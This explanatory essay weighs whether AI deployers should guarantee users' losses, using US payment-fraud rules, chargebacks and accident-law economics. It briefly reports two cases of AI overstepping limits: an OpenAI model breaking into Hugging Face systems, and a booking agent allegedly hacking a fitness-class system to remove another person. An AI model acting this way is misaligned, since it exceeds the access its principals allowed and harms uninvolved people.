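# Whether deployer indemnities and loss guarantees could make AI products safer

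## Who pays for payment fraud under American law

When a thief uses a stolen card to empty an American's bank account, federal law usually makes the bank, rather than the customer, bear most of the loss. Many people credit that rule with giving banks a reason to fight fraud. It raises the question of whether firms that put AI systems into products would build safer products if they promised to pay for losses those products cause.

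### The limits on what a customer can owe

Credit cards have the simpler rule. Under the Truth in Lending Act, a consumer owes at most $50 for unauthorized charges, according to the law professors Gillette and Walt in *Uniformity and Diversity in Payment Systems*.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, cover debit cards. The customer's share of the loss depends on how fast the customer reports the theft, as Benton (2025) explains in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, a guide from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. A customer who tells the bank within two business days of learning that the card is gone owes $50 or the amount stolen, whichever is less. A slower customer can owe up to $500. A customer who doesn't report the theft within 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing it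 can owe everything the thief takes from then until the report, with no limit, plus the $50 or $500 for earlier losses.

Suppose a thief has a customer's debit card and PIN, and the customer finds on a Monday that the card is missing. The two business days end at midnight on Wednesday because the day of discovery does not count.

| Customer reports | Thief takes | Customer bears | Bank bears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
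| After 1 day | $2,000 on Monday night | $50 | $1,950 |
| After 10 days | $400 by Wednesday midnight, $1,600 later | $500 | $1,500 |
| After 100 days; the bank sent the statement on day 30 | The same $2,000, then $1,000 on day 95 | $1,500 | $1,500 |

The last two rows assume the bank can show that a prompt report would have stopped the later withdrawals. If it cannot, the customer owes $50. The customer who waited ten days would also owe only $50 if the thief had taken the whole $2,000 by midnight on Wednesday. The Federal Reserve (1979), which wrote the first version of Regulation E, saw this dependence on the thief's timing as a drawback, since neither the customer nor the bank controls it.

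If the thief debits the account electronically without needing a card or code, the first two tiers don't apply and the customer owes nothing until the 60 days have passed. Many card users owe nothing even when those tiers apply. Benton notes that Visa, Mastercard and Discover typically provide for zero consumer liability on unauthorised debit transactions, with some exclusions, and a bank that adopts that promise in its account agreement has to honour it.

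Some people do end up in the unlimited tier, though. The law firm Riker Danzig, in *New York Supreme Court Holds That Bank Was Not Liable for Unauthorized* (2016), describes a couple who lost about $250,000 in 1,156 transfers over two and a half years. They reported too late, and the court held that the bank was not liable. Even so, the bank had already refunded all but $35,928.44, according to the decision published by the New York courts.

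### What gives the rule its force

A bank can't avoid the $50 limit just by insisting that the customer made the withdrawal. Under the U.S. Code's *Consumer liability* section, the bank has to prove either that the customer authorised the transfer or that it met the conditions for charging the customer a limited share of the loss, which include having told the customer about the rules beforehand. The Federal Reserve expected litigation to cost more than the bank could recover in most cases. The bank therefore tends to bear small disputed losses, whoever was at fault.

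Carelessness does not raise the customer's share of the loss. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, even customers who write the PIN on the card owe no more than customers who memorise it. Some commenters on the draft regulation of December 1978 wanted an exception for negligence. The Federal Reserve refused because it read the Act as using the reporting rules instead of a negligence standard.

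A bank also cannot use an account agreement to make the customer liable for more than the regulation allows. An agreement or a state law can make the customer liable for less, according to the current text in the eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*. A bank that breaks the rules may have to pay more than the original refund. After a trial in 2010, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found a credit union liable under the Act for withdrawals from a customer's account and awarded triple damages, as the statute directs.

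American law does not treat every payment this way. Facciolo, in *Unauthorized Payment Transactions and Who Should Bear the Losses*, contrasts cards with cheques, where account holders whose carelessness substantially contributes to a forged signature can lose the right to object to it. Facciolo also points out that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers only personal and household accounts, so it does not protect a company whose account a thief drains. This limits the analogy with AI, because many AI buyers are companies.

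### What lawmakers were trying to do

It is tempting to suppose that Congress designed all this to make banks invest in security. The history gives that idea only partial support.

The limit on credit card liability grew out of a dispute in the 1960s over working cards that issuers mailed to people who had not asked for them. Kurlander describes a House hearing on truth in lending in August 1967 at which officials had to answer for unsolicited cards instead. By December 1969 the Senate was holding hearings on its own bill. The catalogue entry for U.S. Congress' *Unsolicited credit cards* (1970) gives the bill's two main aims as requiring more care in issuing such cards and limiting what consumers could owe when somebody misused one. In October 1970 Congress added credit card provisions to the *Consumer Credit Protection Act* (1968).

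The bill sought to prevent fraud through a direct duty of care in issuing cards. The idea that the liability limit would itself improve security appeared in the press of the day. Time magazine called the limit a new incentive for corporations to crack down on fraud, and reported that card thieves had taken an estimated $30 million from 15 major oil companies in the previous year. Facciolo, who wants to extend principles from the credit card system to other payments, concedes that the drafters of the Truth in Lending Act did not have those principles in mind.

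Congress set up a National Commission on Electronic Fund Transfers in 1974 to give it expert advice, and the commission reported in October 1977. The commission wanted customers to owe nothing unless the bank could prove both that the customer's negligence had substantially contributed to the loss and that the bank had taken reasonable care. Negligence would have meant only writing the PIN on the card, keeping the two together, or voluntarily letting someone else have them. The Act that Congress passed in November 1978 dropped negligence and tied customers' liability to how quickly they reported the problem. Its statement of purpose, in the U.S. Code (2020), names individual consumer rights as the "primary objective".

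The Federal Reserve considered incentives because the Act required it to publish an economic analysis. It expected customers to report thefts faster, which would cut unauthorised transfers, and banks to tighten their security because they stood to lose more. It also expected some customers to take less care of their cards, since carelessness would cost them nothing extra. It could not quantify any of these effects, and it doubted that the rule would change much at banks that already absorbed such losses. In a 1978 survey of about 135 banks that the Federal Reserve cited, 24.3 per cent absorbed all cash machine losses, 55.8 per cent decided case by case, and only 8.1 per cent made the customer bear all losses up to the time of the report.

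On this record, Congress chiefly meant to protect consumers, and the regulator saw better security as a likely side effect with a possible drawback. Congress's intentions are therefore weak evidence that shifting losses makes anything safer. The rules may still have reduced fraud, but that has to be checked against fraud data.

### Judd v. Citibank

*Judd v. Citibank*, the best-known American case on disputed cash machine withdrawals, shows what the burden of proof is for. Judd, a customer, sued for $800 that Citibank's records showed had been withdrawn from a cash machine on two afternoons in February and March 1980. Judd had an employer's letter confirming that Judd was at work both times, and testified that the card had never been lent and the code never shared or written down. Citibank had computer printouts and a branch manager's testimony that nobody, including bank staff, could retrieve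 a customer's code from the computer. Judge John Marmarellis (1980) put the question as "who (or what) to believe, the person or the machine?" Citibank's witness had admitted that the machines sometimes malfunctioned, and Marmarellis found for Judd.

The rule came from Congress, which had passed it two years before the case. The section on consumer liability had been in force since February 1979, but Marmarellis quoted the 1977 commission with approval and looked forward to legislation. Marmarellis decided the case by weighing the evidence in the ordinary way, so a customer with a less helpful employer might have lost.

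A year later, and three years after Congress passed the Act, another New York judge, Mara Thorpe, applied the Act itself in *Ognibene v. Citibank*. A man at a telephone between two cash machines pretended to talk to customer service while he watched a customer enter a code. He then borrowed the customer's card to "test" the other machine and withdrew $400. Citibank knew of the trick and had put up small signs telling customers not to let others use their cards, but Thorpe thought the signs inadequate because they did not explain the danger. Thorpe held the bank responsible partly because it "has the ability to tighten its security characteristics", which is an argument about prevention, and partly because the Act's primary purpose is consumer protection. Citibank could not collect even the $50, since it had not proved that it gave the customer the required disclosures.

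### Merchants, and payments that customers make themselves

A bank that refunds a customer can sometimes pass the loss to the merchant through a chargeback, the reversal of a card payment. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard set the chargeback rules, which bind banks and merchants by contract. When a customer disputes a charge, the bank that issued the card credits the customer, then sends the transaction back through the network to the merchant's bank, which takes the money from the merchant. The merchant can contest the reversal with evidence, such as proof that the real cardholder placed the order.

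Who pays for card fraud depends largely on how the thief used the card. An online shop usually bears the loss when somebody orders with a stolen card number, unless the shop used an extra identity check that the card network recognises. When a thief uses a stolen card at a till with up-to-date equipment, the issuing bank usually pays. A cash machine withdrawal involves no merchant who could bear the loss. The customer gets the same refund in every case, but the bank has less reason to improve its security when a shop funds the refund than when the bank does.

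All these protections apply only if the payment was unauthorised. Under the Act, as Thorpe explained, this means that someone other than the customer started the transfer without actual authority, the customer got no benefit from it, and the customer had not given that person the means of access to the account. The customer in *Ognibene* qualified because he had handed over the card but had not knowingly revealed the code. If a caller persuades a customer to send $2,000 to a fake landlord, the payment does not qualify, because the customer sent it. This is an authorised push payment scam, and the Act generally gives its victims no right to a refund. A customer who gives account credentials to an AI agent, a system that takes actions on a user's behalf, may have similar difficulty getting a refund if the agent spends the money badly.

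Whether the Act covers wire transfers is in dispute, though banks long treated them as outside it. New York's attorney general sued Citibank on behalf of customers whose money thieves had wired out of their accounts through online banking, and in January 2025 Judge Oetken let the case go ahead in *People of the State of New York v. Citibank, N.A*. In *Federal District Court Finds Consumer Wire Transfers Are Subject to the Electronic*, the law firm Katten called the ruling an apparent departure from decades of case law and noted that it does not bind other courts. Even a final win for New York would protect only customers whose accounts thieves break into, so it would not help the victim of the fake landlord.

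### The corresponding terms for AI products

A *deployer* is a firm that uses an AI system in a product or service it provides to others. A *model developer* trains the underlying model. If an airline runs a customer-service chatbot on a licensed model, the airline is the deployer and the company that trained the model is the developer. One firm can be both, as OpenAI is when it offers ChatGPT.

A *loss guarantee* is a promise to reimburse a user for a defined kind of loss without the user having to prove fault. It is closer to the payment rules than any other promise such firms can make. The maker of an AI shopping agent, for instance, might promise to refund any purchase that goes against the user's instructions. Regulation E in effect imposes such a guarantee on banks, with an *excess* (the first part of a loss, which the claimant must bear) of up to $50 for customers who report promptly.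 Firms sometimes go further than the law requires, as the card networks do with their zero-liability policies.

An *indemnity* is a contractual promise to cover another party's specified losses, often from third-party claims. The seller of an image generator might agree to pay a customer's legal costs and damages if an artist sues the customer for copyright infringement over a generated picture. That promise would not cover money the customer loses when the product fails and nobody sues.

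A *warranty* is a seller's promise that a product will perform as stated, with a remedy if it does not. A transcription service might warrant that its software gets 98 per cent of words right, and refund a month's fee if it falls short. That refund may be far smaller than the harm from one wrongly transcribed drug dose.

A *liability cap* is a contract term that limits the total a party can be made to pay. Suppose a company pays $20,000 a year for an AI coding agent, and the contract caps the seller's liability at one year's fees. If the agent deletes a database that costs $2 million to rebuild, the company can recover at most $20,000, even if the seller was plainly at fault. An AI seller can generally put such a cap in a contract with another business, but a bank cannot use one to avoid refunding a consumer under Regulation E.

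## The case for making AI deployers pay for losses

In the deleted-database example, the liability cap leaves the buyer with $1.98 million of a $2 million loss, although the seller built and tested the agent. The best argument for moving such losses to the seller comes from accident law, and it holds even if the seller did nothing wrong.

### The least-cost avoider

From the 1960s the law professor Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should focus less on fault and more on who could have prevented the accident cheaply. Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* (2008), describe the aim as minimising a total that includes the harm from accidents, spending on prevention, the hardship when a heavy loss falls on one person, and the expense of running the courts. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, concluded that, for efficiency,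 accident costs should fall on whoever "can most cheaply avoid them". Lawyers and economists call that party the *least-cost avoider*. Calabresi and Melamed also thought a society might have fairness reasons to place the costs on someone else.

Courts can apply this idea more easily than they can apply negligence. To find an airline negligent over its chatbot's wrong answer, a court must decide how much testing the airline should have done. Under a test that Calabresi proposed with J. T. Hirschoff, which Pardolesi and Tassone quote, the court asks only who was best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the comparison. If that was the airline, it pays for the loss and can decide for itself how much testing is worthwhile.

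Sometimes nobody knows which party could prevent a loss at the lowest cost (the "least-cost avoider"). Calabresi and Melamed would then put the loss on whoever can most cheaply bargain with that party. An AI deployer often fits that description, since it already has contracts with its users and the model developer.

Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that the idea assumes either party could prevent the accident alone. If both need to act, a rule that puts the whole loss on one of them gives the other no reason to do so.

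### Cooter and Rubin on payment losses

The thief ought to pay for payment fraud, but *An examination of the fraud liability shift in consumer card-based payment systems* (Douglass, 2009) assumes that the thief is out of reach, so one of the innocent parties has to bear the loss. Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin's 1987 article, "A Theory of Loss Allocation for Consumer Payments", offers a way to choose which one, based on three principles that Facciolo lists as loss spreading, loss reduction and loss imposition.

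Under the loss-spreading argument, the party that can absorb a loss most easily should bear it. A theft of $2,000 may leave a customer unable to pay the rent. A bank with a million customers can expect a fairly steady number of thefts each year and can recover the money by charging everyone slightly more.

The principle of loss reduction favours placing losses on the party that can prevent them. A bank can redesign its cards and watch for unusual transactions, which customers can't do. But customers can guard their codes and report a theft quickly, so the principle also makes them bear some of the loss.

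Loss imposition concerns the cost of making someone pay for a loss. A simple rule that ignores fault is cheap to apply, whereas investigating whether a customer was careless with a card can easily cost more than the thief took.

Cooter and Rubin concluded that the bank should bear the whole loss if only the bank could have reduced it. If the customer could also have reduced it, they wanted "strict and divided liability, with a relatively low limit on the consumer portion". By "strict" they meant regardless of negligence. They thought most payment losses were of the second kind, so their theory supports something close to the $50 rule for debit cards.

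Later writers put more weight on technology. Ronald Mann, whom Facciolo also discusses, thought the American rules rested on an unstated premise that the best way to reduce losses in such systems is to change their technology and design, which only the operator can do. If the premise holds for card networks, it is at least as plausible for chatbots, since their users can't redesign them.

### A model of care and loss shares

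The argument about incentives fits in one line of algebra. Shavell's basic model has a firm choose how much to spend on care, *x*, knowing that more care lowers the probability of an accident. Adding a term for the firm's share of the loss gives the problem a deployer faces, which is to choose *x* so as to minimise

x + s · p(x) · L

Here *p(x)* is the chance of a loss when the deployer spends *x* on care, *L* is the size of the loss, and *s* is the share the deployer pays. With a full guarantee, *s* is 1 and the deployer pays the total cost, so the cheapest choice for the deployer is also the cheapest for society. If *s* is 0, the deployer's cheapest choice is to spend nothing on care.

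Suppose a shopping agent has 10,000 users and each year makes a bad $2,000 purchase for 50 of them, for an expected loss of $100,000. A safeguard that costs $30,000 a year would cut the bad purchases to 20 and the loss to $40,000. Someone should buy the safeguard, because it would prevent $60,000 in losses a year, twice what it costs.

The deployer gains from buying only if its share of the saving, *s* × $60,000, is more than the $30,000, which means *s* must be more than one half.

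| Terms offered to users | Deployer's share of losses | Deployer's yearly cost without the safeguard | Deployer's yearly cost with it | Buys it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment capped at $200 per user | 10% | $10,000 | $34,000 | No |
| Half of each loss refunded | 50% | $50,000 | $50,000 | No reason either way |
| Everything above a $50 excess refunded | 97.5% | $97,500 | $69,000 | Yes |
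| Full refund | 100% | $100,000 | $70,000 | Yes |

The $50 excess hardly changes the deployer's decision, which supports Cooter and Rubin's view that leaving customers a small share of the loss does little harm. By contrast, a cap can remove the incentive almost completely. In practice, a deployer with no legal duty to pay still loses something when angry users leave, so *s* is rarely zero.

Suppose the users could get the same reduction themselves, but only by checking every purchase, which would take each of them $20 worth of time a year. Together they would spend $200,000 worth of time to save $60,000. A user who bears the whole risk expects to lose $10 a year without checking and $4 with it, and won't spend $20 to save $6. So if the loss is left with users, nobody takes extra care, and the bad purchases continue even though a $30,000 safeguard would have prevented most of them.

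Each user would pay the deployer $3 a year to install the safeguard. If all 10,000 knew the odds and could act together, they would get it without any guarantee, but in most markets users can't easily learn the odds or coordinate.

If users could instead prevent the same losses by changing a setting, at a cost of 50 cents each or $5,000 in total, they would be the least-cost avoiders. A full guarantee might then lead the deployer to spend $30,000 on a problem that users could have solved for a sixth of that amount. The case for deployer guarantees therefore depends on facts about particular products.

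Shavell adds that the liability rule also affects how much of a risky product firms sell. Under a negligence rule, a deployer that has bought the safeguard has taken proper care and owes nothing for the remaining $40,000 of losses. If the product earns $50,000 a year before the $30,000 cost of the safeguard, the deployer keeps $20,000 and continues selling it. A deployer that guaranteed every loss would lose $20,000, and would have to charge more, find a better safeguard or withdraw the product.

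Two of the model's assumptions are questionable. Shavell assumes that firms and their victims are strangers, like drivers and pedestrians, but a deployer has a contract with its users and charges them a price. He also assumes that the firm can always afford the safeguard. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) drops that second assumption and finds that making an AI model's developer liable for accidents further down the chain raises the return on safety spending, but also lowers everyone's profits, which leaves less money for safety. Which effect is larger depends on the kind of safety costs.

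### The argument applied to AI

The case for guarantees by AI deployers needs four premises about who can do what.

The first argument is that deployers can see patterns of failure that individual users cannot. If a shopping agent keeps buying non-refundable tickets on one airline's website, each user sees only their own ticket, while the deployer may have 500 complaints and 500 logs. This is less true when a business runs the product on its own computers and sends no logs back.

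A second premise is that deployers control the safeguards. They can require the agent to get approval before spending more than a set amount, limit which files it can delete, test each update before release and withdraw a bad one. Users can check the results, but people buy agents largely to avoid doing the work themselves. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) proposes allocating liability according to each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. A deployer that licenses a model may have only partial control, because it cannot retrain the model.

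The third premise concerns price. In the example, refunds and the safeguard together cost $70,000, or $7 for each of the 10,000 users. Instead of facing a 1 in 200 chance of losing $2,000, each user now pays $7. Spreading losses across users in this way is an old argument for making manufacturers pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) takes it from Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court and applies it to most companies that train or deploy AI. Traynor wrote in 1944 that a manufacturer could insure against injuries and that the cost could then be "distributed among the public as a cost of doing business". His argument is about compensation and who finally pays, so it would hold even if the refunds prevented no losses.

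Spreading losses also works less well when many occur at once, which rarely happens to a bank. A deployer can predict the cost of fifty separate bad purchases a year, but a faulty update that misleads every user on the same afternoon could produce 10,000 claims of $2,000 each. A small deployer could not pay the resulting $20 million.

The last premise is that whoever pays for losses will look for better ways to prevent them. This matters for AI because nobody yet knows which safeguards work best. Under a negligence rule, a firm avoids liability by doing what courts expect. Facciolo gives the example of American cheque law, where "ordinary care" means following the commercial standards that prevail among banks in the area, so a customer can hardly win by arguing that the bank should have tried something new. A deployer that pays for every covered loss, however, gains from any method that prevents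 those losses, including methods that courts don't yet expect.

Claims would also show a deployer which weaknesses to fix. Moore and Anderson (2011), in *Economics and Internet Security*, describe a model by Böhme and Moore in which a defender does not know which of several weak points an attacker will choose. Such a defender can rationally protect little at first, wait for attacks and then fix what failed. This approach leads to steady improvement only if the defender bears the losses from those failures. Moore and Anderson observe that systems often fail because the organisations defending them do not bear the full cost of failure.

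Card payments show how a safeguard can go underused when one firm bears its cost and another gets most of the benefit. By 2009 Visa and Mastercard had developed password checks for online purchases, but adoption was surprisingly low. Douglass explains that the banks issuing the cards had little reason to push customers to enrol, because the checks mostly saved merchants money and moved the fraud losses to the banks.

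### Refunds without proof of fault

A user who sues for negligence has to prove what the deployer did, what a careful deployer would have done, and that the difference caused the loss. Proving this for an AI product may require expert witnesses and access to test records. Under a loss guarantee, the user only has to show that a covered loss happened. If the guarantee covers purchases the AI makes against the user's instructions, the instructions and the receipt may be enough.

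Shavell makes the same comparison for courts. Under strict liability, where the injurer pays regardless of fault, a court needs to observe only the harm. Under negligence, it also needs to know how much care the injurer took and how much would have been best. The negligence standard can't include care that a court can't observe, so the injurer has no legal reason to take that care. Much of the care that makes an AI product safe is probably unobservable to a court, such as how thoroughly somebody read the failed test cases before release.

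Lawsuits also cost too much for many small claims to be worth bringing. Shavell cites estimates that administering the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive, and notes that victims sue only when the harm exceeds their own cost of suing. In one of Shavell's examples, an injurer could prevent a near-certain loss of $100 by spending $1, but a suit would cost the victim $200. The injurer knows the victim won't sue, so it doesn't spend the dollar, and the loss happens. If the victim were certain to sue, the injurer would spend the dollar and the expected total cost would fall from $100 to $4. Similarly, a right to sue over a $2,000 purchase may leave *s* close to zero if a lawyer would cost $5,000.

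In *The Code, the Consumer, and the Institutional Structure of the Common Law* (1997), Rubin found the same weakness in American commercial law, which relies on consumers to enforce their rights by suing. The cost deters many of them, and merchants usually outspend those who do sue. Rubin proposed awards of lawyers' fees, public enforcement and government testing of products. A loss guarantee addresses the same problem by making most of the lawsuits unnecessary.

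A guarantee could also remove a disincentive to safety testing. Under a negligence rule, a company's own safety tests can be used as evidence that it knew of a risk and released the product anyway. A commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post from 2026, suggests that this could lead AI companies to avoid looking for risks. With no-fault payment, a company owes the same amount whether or not it looked.

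Guarantees also have enforcement costs. Shavell expects strict liability to bring more claims than negligence, with each claim cheaper to settle, and doesn't think theory can determine which rule costs more in total. Deployers would have to check claims for fraud and decide borderline ones. They would also define which losses are covered, and a narrow definition can make a generous guarantee worthless.

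### Moore on cybercrime

In *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs* (2025), the cybersecurity researcher Tyler Moore describes a personal dispute with PayPal that was decided by the definition of an unauthorised payment. In April 2024 Moore paid a false request for $789.99 through PayPal, after a misunderstanding with a spouse about whether it was genuine. PayPal closed the dispute 18 minutes after opening it, because Moore had made the payment and so it did not count as unauthorised. PayPal's messages that evening did not suggest calling the bank. The payment took more than another day to clear, and a quick call would probably have stopped it. A PayPal operator gave that advice on 29 April, but the payment had cleared at four that morning. Moore argues that PayPal handled the case this way because it had no money at stake.

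Moore then sorted the losses Americans reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center by who usually pays. Banks and other intermediaries usually pay for the first group, which includes card and cheque fraud, identity theft and phishing. Victims usually pay for the second, which includes investment fraud, romance scams and fake invoices sent to businesses.

| Reported losses | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
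| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intermediaries usually pay | $915 million | $895 million | $628 million |
| Victims usually pay | $6.7 billion | $9.9 billion | $11.5 billion |

The first group had more reports in 2023 (about 383,000, against 300,000 for the second) but a much smaller average loss (about $1,600, against $38,000). Moore concludes that intermediaries control fraud fairly well when they have to pay for it, and that criminals have moved to crimes that intermediaries don't have to pay for. Moore would therefore make intermediaries liable for more kinds of fraud, including the fake invoices. A business may never have seen such a scam, but its bank has dealt with them for years and can spot unusual payments. Moore would exempt money-transfer firms that can't tell what a payment is for.

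The reasoning about who can see and stop a fraud is persuasive, but the figures are weak evidence for it. A customer whose bank has already refunded a stolen $500 has little reason to tell the FBI, so the first group's reported losses are probably too low. The crimes also differ in ways unrelated to liability. An investment fraud can take someone's life savings, while a credit limit usually caps the loss from a stolen card. Investment fraud and fake business invoices made up $7.5 billion of the second group's losses in 2023. Ransomware, extortion and employment fraud, whose victims also usually bear the loss, each caused smaller reported losses than card and cheque fraud. A stronger test would follow one kind of fraud before and after a change in who paid.

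If Moore is right that criminals who meet strong defenses move to other targets, guarantees might do more to reduce an AI product's own mistakes than to reduce crime. Stopping an agent from misreading ticket conditions doesn't cause the same mistake elsewhere.

### Who makes the case

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued for deployer liability in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Guardian, 24 June 2026), writing that "AI agents are agents of the person or organization that deploys them". They welcomed a German ruling that made Google liable for its AI search summaries and a Canadian decision that held Air Canada to a discount its chatbot had promised. Air Canada had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

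They also raised the case closest to payment fraud. Visa and OpenAI had announced a partnership to build agents that shop for people, and Schneier and Sanders asked whether Visa would take responsibility for a purchase the customer didn't want. If it wouldn't, they saw no reason for anyone to trust the system. They accepted that liability might make AI lawyers and doctors unprofitable, and wrote, "We're OK with this outcome." In Shavell's terms, they want liability to reduce the amount of risky activity as well as make deployers take more care.

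*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* goes further and proposes making anyone who deploys a model liable for its actions, under criminal as well as civil law. Its anonymous author wrote it after an OpenAI model broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The author argues that having to pay regardless of fault would make companies invest in "actually reducing the harm, rather than bureaucratic processes that render them blameless". Several commenters accepted civil liability but rejected criminal liability, which the least-cost-avoider argument does not require.

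Legal scholars have made narrower proposals. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns that the more people treat software as an independent agent, the more companies will try to limit their liability for what it does. *Delegation Rights* (2026) would make an agent's provider responsible when the agent exceeds its permissions, and the account holder responsible for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding required warnings. A loss guarantee could divide responsibility in much the same way. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (13 August 2026), the law professor Anat Lior said that the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for companies whose hosting or deployment choices contribute to the harm.

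Brookings' *AI needs more regulation, not less* directly compares AI with credit cards. It credits a 1974 law limiting cardholders' liability with raising public trust and helping the industry grow. Congress actually enacted the $50 limit in 1970, and more trust and more cards do not necessarily mean less fraud.

Most of these writers want the law to impose liability, which is different from asking firms to promise payment. The difference matters to people harmed by an agent that someone else is using. Axios reports that an Australian user asked an agent for a place in a full fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. A liability law might compensate the person who lost the place, but a guarantee to the agent's users would not.

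American law is unlikely to make AI deployers pay for losses soon. No American jurisdiction has enacted strict liability for AI products, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, and the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to create it under current law if they see AI as socially useful. The European Union's revised product liability rules, which cover AI systems released from 9 December 2026, make producers strictly liable for defects. A court can presume a defect if the producer withholds technical evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A user with a loss guarantee would not have to argue that the product was defective. For now, American users will mostly get that protection from deployers that choose to offer it, perhaps to show buyers that they trust their own products.

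## The case for leaving losses to contract

Banks can't contract out of Regulation E, but American law mostly lets an AI vendor and a business customer divide losses as they like. Some economists and lawyers think that is the better approach. They argue that customers know best how they will use a product and what a failure would cost them, that liability caps keep prices down, and that vendors with safe products will offer guarantees without being required to.

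### What a cap does to the price

Customers of the same product can lose very different amounts. Suppose the coding agent that costs $20,000 a year deletes a database for one customer in 200 each year. Nine in ten customers keep backups and would each lose $4,000 in staff time, while the rest keep none and would each lose $2 million.

A vendor that guaranteed every loss in full would pay out an average of $1,018 a year per customer and would have to add about that much to the price. Customers with backups would pay $1,018 for cover worth $20 to them. Some would leave for a cheaper vendor that promised less, and the first vendor would have to charge the rest even more.

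If the vendor capped the guarantee at one year's fee, it would cost only $28 per customer and still fully cover everyone with backups. The customer without backups would bear an expected loss of $9,900 a year, which is a good reason to spend, say, $3,000 a year on backups.

But neither side can calculate the expected loss alone, because only the customer knows what the database is worth and only the vendor knows how often the agent deletes one. A customer who thinks the chance of a deletion is 1 in 10,000 expects to lose $198 a year and won't buy the backups. The argument also covers only losses to the people who signed the contract.

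### How card networks divide losses

AI vendors put the contract view into practice when they write liability caps into their standard terms. Epstein and Brown (2008) argued for it openly in *Cybersecurity in the Payment Card Industry*. A simple card purchase often involves five parties: the cardholder, the merchant, each one's bank, and the network. A thief who breaks in at one weak point can use the stolen card details at other merchants. Epstein and Brown therefore doubted that any one party was the least-cost avoider. Someone has to coordinate precautions along the whole chain, and they thought a public body was unlikely to know enough to do this better than the participants.

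Epstein and Brown criticised a new Minnesota law that made merchants liable for data breaches. They argued that it would be expensive to administer and that merchants who disliked it could stop taking cards. They objected to legislators dividing the losses but accepted some public role, exempting fraud and identity theft from their broader conclusion that government should keep out of the card industry. Both disclosed that they had consulted for Visa.

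Cooper and Zywicki (2017), in *A Chip Off the Old Block or a New Direction*, add that a payment network should tolerate some fraud, because extra security slows payments and blocks some honest customers. The network should instead minimise the total cost of fraud and of preventing it. They cite a report from August 2016 that paying with a chip card took 13 seconds on average, compared with 6 for swiping. AI products involve a similar trade-off. A shopping agent that asked for approval at every step would make few unwanted purchases but save its users little time.

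The main example of a good private rule in the case for contract dates from October 2015, when Visa and Mastercard shifted losses from counterfeit cards, which card issuers had generally borne, to merchants without chip readers. A reader cost roughly $500 to $1,000, and merchants were free not to buy one. A sandwich shop that counterfeiters rarely visited could keep its old machine and accept the risk, while an electronics shop had good reason to upgrade. A law requiring chip readers everywhere would have made the sandwich shop pay for protection it barely needed.

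American courts have held banks in card networks to such bargains. In late 2012, thieves broke into the systems of Schnuck Markets, a grocery chain, and exposed data from about 2.4 million cards. Four banks that had refunded customers and replaced cards sued the grocer for more than the network's rules gave them. The Seventh Circuit ruled against the banks in *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets, Incorporated* (2018). The court reasoned that they had accepted the network's remedies when they joined, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2018), though none of them had negotiated with Schnucks itself. An AI deployer could be in a similar position if its contract with a cloud company limited what it could recover from a model developer further up the chain.

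### Levitin on bargaining power

The economist Ronald Coase argued that parties who can bargain at no cost will reach an efficient arrangement no matter who the law first holds responsible for a loss. Levitin (2011), in *Private Disordering*, argues that nothing like this happens in card networks. The networks have too many participants for them all to bargain with each other, so the most powerful party sets the rules. Losses often fall on whoever is least likely to leave when the terms get worse, even if that party can do little to prevent fraud.

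This contradicts the assumption behind Cooper and Zywicki's model that a network will act roughly as a benevolent planner would. They find little evidence of market failure, but much of that conclusion depends on this assumption.

Part of the disagreement is about whether merchants can realistically stop accepting cards. Epstein and Brown thought they could. Cooper and Zywicki cite a July 2015 survey of small businesses in which a quarter of those not planning to install chip readers by that October said they would stop taking cards at the till. Some of them may not have followed through, because they would have had to turn away customers who carry no cash.

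Part of Levitin's evidence is that nearly identical card systems have different liability rules and security standards in different countries, which suggests that some of them are badly designed. Cooper and Zywicki attribute the different standards to the price and speed of telephone lines. Where lines were slow and expensive, banks could not check each payment as it happened, so they needed cards and codes that were harder to misuse. American banks had cheap, fast lines and could rely on checking payments centrally. This explains some of the differences in technology, but it doesn't show that the losses fell on the right party.

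Contracts in the payment card industry seem not to give enough of the losses to a party that could help prevent them. A merchant's bank is responsible for ensuring that the merchant follows the industry's data security standard. Yet Hayashi, Moore and Sullivan point out in *The Economics of Retail Payments Security* that the bank generally does not share the cost of compensating cardholders and card issuers after a breach. They think banks might supervise merchants more thoroughly if they did.

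Levitin proposes that regulators set up a system for coordinating card security in which every group of participants is adequately represented. He also proposes that they enforce antitrust law more vigorously against network rules that restrict merchants' pricing, so that the cost of each payment method, including the cost of fraud, faces more competition.

Levitin's *Commentary* (2015) also defends the federal limits on what cardholders owe for fraud as protecting the party with the least market power. Levitin concedes that consumers who don't pay for fraud care little about small differences in security. A merchant can therefore adopt a faster but less secure way of paying, and other merchants and banks bear some of the resulting fraud. Making consumers pay more might correct this, but Levitin considers it politically impossible. The alternative is to set minimum security standards, and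 he expects deciding who writes them to be "a real mess".

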